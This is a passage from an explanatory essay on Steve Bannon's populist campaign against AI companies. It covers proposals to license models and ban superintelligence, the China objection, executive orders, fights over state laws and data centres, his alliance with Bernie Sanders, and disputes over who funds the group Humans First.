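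Supporters of licensing know about this gap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that reviewers might also consider AI that does research by itself and high-impact uses inside the companies. The Declaration goes further and calls for review before the development of highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control.

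The Statement also makes the decision depend on scientists and the public, while the May letter leaves it to the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI to serve at least as a technical adviser until Congress creates a dedicated agency.

A person can consistently support both banning superintelligence and regulating other AI, just as a country can license ordinary power stations and forbid private companies to make nuclear weapons. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

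It is hard to draw the line between what officials may license and what the law forbids, and Bannon has not offered a test of his own. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably cover models already on sale. The Statement sets a much higher bar: outperforming all humans at essentially everything. Under that definition, officials could approve one stronger model after another and notice only afterwards that the latest had met it.

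Another problem with Bannon's proposal is who would grant the licenses. He had already called the White House technology office captive to the broligarchs, yet in May he asked the same White House to decide which of their products were safe. Captured officials could protect the companies by certifying whatever they made. Breaking up the companies, as he also wants, could slow the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessors could work quickly partly because there are only about five frontier labs, and a breakup might create more.

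### The objection about China

The most common argument against all these proposals is that they would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, allowing China to take the lead. Bannon first questions the motives of the people who make this argument. He told The Harvard Salient that the oligarchs cited the Chinese Communist Party as a reason they had to grow and the government should not break them up. This is a fair warning about self-interest, but China could be a serious competitor even if American companies profit from saying so.

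Bannon also wants the government to cut China off from American chips, money and technology before it turns to rules at home. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, he said the United States should first "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. He called for "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The reasoning is that Chinese labs rely on American products to keep up, so they would fall behind without them, and the United States could then go slower.

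Evidence from 2026 supports the first half of this. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources on Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab that uses Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost those chips entirely.

Chinese labs also learn from American models through distillation. They train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves much of the work of making it capable. *American Innovation*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, presents theft as the reason China has not fallen irrecoverably behind. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), one American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing, but two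 people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. An embargo on chips would not stop distillation, because anyone who can use an American model can collect its answers.

So a quarantine would probably slow Chinese labs without stopping them. That may be enough to offset a testing programme that delays each American model by a few weeks or months, but not a ban on superintelligence that could last for decades, since a Chinese lab that needed twice as long would still build it. At the same event, Sanders proposed a treaty under which both countries would pause. A treaty would need Beijing's consent and some way to catch cheating, but it would cover China's own work, which Bannon's plan would allow to continue.

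The order of his steps could also delay rules at home indefinitely if they have to wait until no smuggled chip reaches China, and the companies he opposes would gain from the delay. The government was not moving steadily towards a quarantine either. Bannon had objected when it let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, according to an opinion article in The Fulcrum. In September 2026 the America First Policy Institute's *AI and Emerging Technology* carried a warning that such chips were "moving into China again".

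### Why he asks the president and not Congress

Bannon told the Assembly that a law to slow AI down would not get through Congress quickly enough. He called instead for "executive action", Stan (2026) reported in *"Hit the brakes": Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*. This was consistent with the May letter, whose signatories had already asked for an executive order.

Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* contrasts Bannon with Casar, who wants Congress to limit concentrated power and pay regulators to enforce the limits. Bannon would rather have a president use concentrated power against the technology industry. This suits his position, since he has no seat in Congress but has spent years cultivating Trump's supporters. It also fits his belief that superintelligence could arrive soon, because a president can sign an order in a day, while Congress may need years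 to agree on a law.

An executive order would be fast, but Trump or any later president could withdraw it just as quickly, which makes it a weak basis for a ban meant to last until scientists agree. An order also cannot create the criminal penalties in the Declaration, and Americans for Responsible Innovation assumes that a dedicated agency would need an act of Congress. The request is somewhat ironic, because Bannon accuses the oligarchs of not believing in self-government while proposing to bypass the elected legislature, though he would still rely on an elected president.

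Executive control can also be hard for the public to follow. In October, Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published the framework it was applying to AI models. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. A populist who wants ordinary people to control AI would need the rules to be public, as laws passed by Congress must be.

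Humans First released its own programme that month, an "America First AI Policy". Its proposals include export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Both match positions Bannon already held, since he wants to keep American chips from China and has fought Elon Musk over visas for skilled foreign workers. But Bannon is not known to have publicly endorsed the programme, and his signature on the May letter does not commit him to it.

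The two measures could also work against each other. Export controls are meant to keep Chinese labs behind, but tighter visa rules could keep foreign AI researchers out of American companies, and some of them might work in China instead.

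## What has the campaign achieved, and who opposes it?

Bannon has been on the winning side of one important vote in Congress, and since spring 2026 the government has moved some way towards the testing he wants. He has not won mandatory approval of new models, a ban on superintelligence or a halt to data centres. Trump still wants America to build AI faster than China. It is hard to show that Bannon caused even the changes he welcomes.

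### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Bannon campaigned against the clause on War Room. His side calls this kind of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws, "AI amnesty" because it would free companies from state rules before Congress had written national ones. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied a version of the clause to federal broadband money. He then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she soon abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

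Bannon got the result he wanted, but the vote is poor evidence of his influence. Every Democrat voted for removal, and many Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to the clause. Opposition was also weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz joined the majority once he had lost.

In January 2026, the journalist Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell told Bannon on War Room that three coalitions shared his opposition to the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. She listed populists worried about jobs, security hawks worried about China, and family groups worried about chatbots and children (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Bannon called the dispute "by far the most vicious" he had seen in Washington.

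Even after the campaign's victory in the Senate, Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. In May 2026, Axios reported that most people in the White House still wanted to overturn the majority of state AI laws. By September, Bannon was rallying opposition to an administration strategy that bars states from passing their own AI laws, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

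### The warning of December 2025

Shortly before Trump signed the order against state laws, Bannon told Axios that the broligarchs were "detested not simply by MAGA but America as a whole", and warned that AI policies favouring them would drive away some of Trump's most committed supporters. According to Axios, cited in AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, Republicans could not easily change course because Trump had tied himself so closely to AI that they had become "the AI party". They would benefit if AI soon brought growth and jobs, but voters would blame them if the benefits came only after several years of job losses.

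Trump did not change course, but by the following autumn the first part of the prediction looked right. The Wall Street Journal counted advertisements criticising data centres in more than 70 House and Senate races since 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund that launched with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors, reported no new donations between July and September 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund faced an electorate that wanted regulation.

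This does not yet show that Republicans would lose an election over AI. Voters judge a party on many issues, and someone who dislikes a data centre may be worried about their electricity bill rather than the power of the broligarchs.

### A voluntary order in June 2026

In May 2026 Bannon signed the letter asking Trump to require government approval of dangerous models. Weeks later Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework instead. The framework would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Companies can therefore decline to take part, and officials who find a danger cannot use the framework to stop a release.

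Before the letter appeared, Google, Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI and other companies had agreed to give the government early access for national security reviews, the Washington Examiner reported. Those agreements may have influenced the order more than the letter did.

Officials also had their own reasons for concern. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the banks to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Bannon covered the meeting on April 10, in a broadcast transcribed in StationLM's *Massive Populist Protests In Ireland* (2026). He said Bessent had been a War Room contributor for many years, which suggests one way the show might reach the cabinet. But Bannon cited Bessent's alarm to support his own, and there is no evidence that he caused it.

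The government soon went further than the order. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In an October analysis, Conner called the result a de facto licensing system, which is closer to what Bannon had asked for than the order was.

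Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* also describes a more hands-on administration. It notes that one prominent accelerationist, David Sacks, had moved to an advisory role and another, Sriram Krishnan, had left. It does not credit Bannon with these moves or with the change in policy.

### Data centres

Bannon has taken a harder line on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. On the April 10 broadcast he hosted an opponent of a 4.4-million-square-foot project in central Florida and promised to start "naming names" of politicians who took money from the industry's political funds. He later backed a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban building new data centres. He says that if the country gets AI wrong, "none of that other stuff is going to matter".

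A ban on building data centres would slow the whole industry without anyone having to define superintelligence. But it would not distinguish between uses, and a data centre can serve a hospital as well as a laboratory trying to build superintelligence.

The Jerusalem Post reports that by early September the Sanders bill had no Senate co-sponsors and the House version had the support of only 14 Democrats. House leaders instead scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to protect households from rising energy costs. Trump wrote on social media that the only reason for a community to refuse data centres was that it wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

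Opponents did better in the states. Republican Governor Greg Abbott of Texas and Democratic Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had promoted the industry, but both later moved to pause or restrict some projects.

Humans First held protests across the country on July 18, and in August its chair, Amy Kremer, was leading a bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt", according to *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026). Transformer's reporter attended a July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where residents had been fighting a data center project at council meetings before the national campaign joined them. Most of the protesters she interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties.

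### On a stage with Sanders

The Future of Life Institute brought Bannon and Sanders together at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026. Stan puts the audience at several hundred, citing the New York Times. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists speakers including Senator Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, a mother whose son had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears.

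Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff. He said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He also challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want strict rules.

Bannon spoke next and attacked the same people. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he said, according to Curi. The weekend before, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development. Bannon took this as an admission and told Axios that the oligarchs had "lied from the beginning about the dangers of acceleration".

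The two men disagreed about China, with Sanders proposing a treaty and Bannon a quarantine. They also differ about Trump. Sanders called the president's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", but Bannon wants executive action and so has to persuade him.

Party politics also limits the alliance, because its members can support the same policy but still want opposing parties to win. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, said before the event that she hoped Democrats would campaign on AI safety and use it to swing the election. Bannon wants Republicans to take up the issue to avoid losing.

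Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were fighting for the same thing. The alliance has given the institute a much wider audience but has not yet led to a law. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, though there is no evidence that the event persuaded her.

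### Trump, Johnson and the race with China

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that weekend that AI companies rather than Congress should police safety. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN, as quoted in NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). He said rushing into regulation would lose the race and threaten every American. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "negative forces" were raising the dangers.

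Bannon understates the argument against an American pause on AI when he attacks the oligarchs. If the country with the best AI gains a lasting military and economic advantage, a pause could leave Americans less safe, even if everything he says about the industry is true.

The argument is weaker against testing, and Trump himself said "we can put guardrails". Johnson's plan to rely on the companies was awkward because some of their leaders had just asked for a slowdown. Sacks distrusted that request and, like Andreessen before him, warned that large companies might use regulation to protect themselves.

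The administration also blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for promoting AI "doom". Critics called this a distraction from growing public concern, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

### "Super Intelligence" and "the enemy"

On September 29, 2026, two weeks after the Assembly, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order applies to federal agencies' official communications and followed a White House summit with technology executives.

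The new name causes a problem for Bannon because the statement he signed in 2025 uses "superintelligence" in the strict sense, while the government now uses the word even for ordinary chatbots. A call to ban superintelligence can therefore sound like a call to ban all AI, whether or not Trump intended this.

On October 8 Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the new term "THE ENEMY!" De La Garza (2026), in *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*, notes that Trump gave no further explanation. Read literally, the post is about people who use the old name and mentions neither Bannon nor critics of AI. The headline of Kyrylenko (2026), *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, extends the label to people who resist the technology. Some of Trump's supporters reacted badly to the post, according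 to Raw Story's *'What has happened to you?'* (2026). Bannon is not known to have replied to the order or the post.

Meanwhile, the administration was studying some of the dangers that worry its critics. At its first meeting that month, a government body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and on whether people can keep control of the models. It also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to set up a way to report incidents.

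### Who pays for conservative criticism of AI?

On July 23, 2026, Fox News reported in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) that left-wing activists were behind Humans First, which calls itself a conservative movement. The conservative site Townhall repeated the charge in stronger terms that day in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion* (Curtis, 2026), which called the group's description of itself "a lie".

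Fox had more evidence about the people involved in the protests than about their funding. It found that an Illinois chapter of the Green Party had helped to organise one of the July protests and that a Green-affiliated congressional candidate had organised another. It also said that footage of five protests showed small crowds. None of this proves that the left controls Humans First, which had invited local groups to sign up for the protests. Campaigns against data centres will attract Greens, and the small crowds show weak support rather than secret funding.

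Records of the group's origins are stronger evidence. Two staff members of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money to start. The center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation rooted in effective altruism and backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which made an earlier version of the charge, puts the sum at more than $12 million and calls Humans First a vehicle for censorship.

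Humans First launched in March with separate left and right wings. In April it became a purely conservative group under Kremer. Joe Allen, who had helped create it, quit over the split.

Kremer replied in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years, that the group was already separate from the center when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". She later told Transformer that she was "not for sale" and had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. She also said that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, and she declined to give its size. Her denial can be true even though the group owes its start to an organisation that Moskovitz helped to fund.

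Some of the accusers have interests of their own. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, is also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns for fewer rules on AI. Townhall's article promoted the Innovation Council and its posts about low turnout. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) found that two of the Innovation Council's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. The third appears to be a consultant who oversees JD Vance's relations with donors.

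Craft says that it is not a donor and that employees may serve on boards in a personal capacity. The group promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, but its political fund closed without raising or spending anything. It remains unclear who pays for the group's other work. Transformer, which published both this investigation and the profile of Kremer, also has a conflict of interest. It discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

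The account of Humans First's origins comes from an interested party but is largely accurate. Those origins do not necessarily discredit the group. Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, wrote in 2021 that there was nothing inherently wrong with a conservative organisation taking liberal money, though he was warier of nominal conservatives who then moved quickly to the left (Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*). Kremer has mostly hired people from Trump's campaigns and movement, which is hard to reconcile with a left-wing takeover.

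The charge also does little to explain Bannon's views. The Center for AI Safety's money may have helped to organise conservatives, but Allen says his talks with the center began in summer 2025, more than four years after War Room's first broadcasts on transhumanism.

### What Republican voters think

Republicans are about as worried about AI as Democrats. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Transformer also cites a more recent poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figures deserve more caution than Pew's.

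These numbers help Bannon because they show that a Republican who demands regulation is not defying the party's voters. They cannot show that War Room changed anyone's mind. Democrats, few of whom take their opinions from Bannon, gave almost the same answers. Republicans could have formed their views from news about layoffs, their children's use of chatbots or a nearby data centre.

A poll that found War Room's audience more worried than other Republicans would not establish that the show was the cause, since people who already distrust technology companies have more reason to listen. To measure the show's effect, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they started listening and compare them with similar people who never did. Allen told Transformer that the time for getting people to wake up about AI has "long since passed", and that the main task now is teaching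 them to recognise false and exaggerated stories about it.
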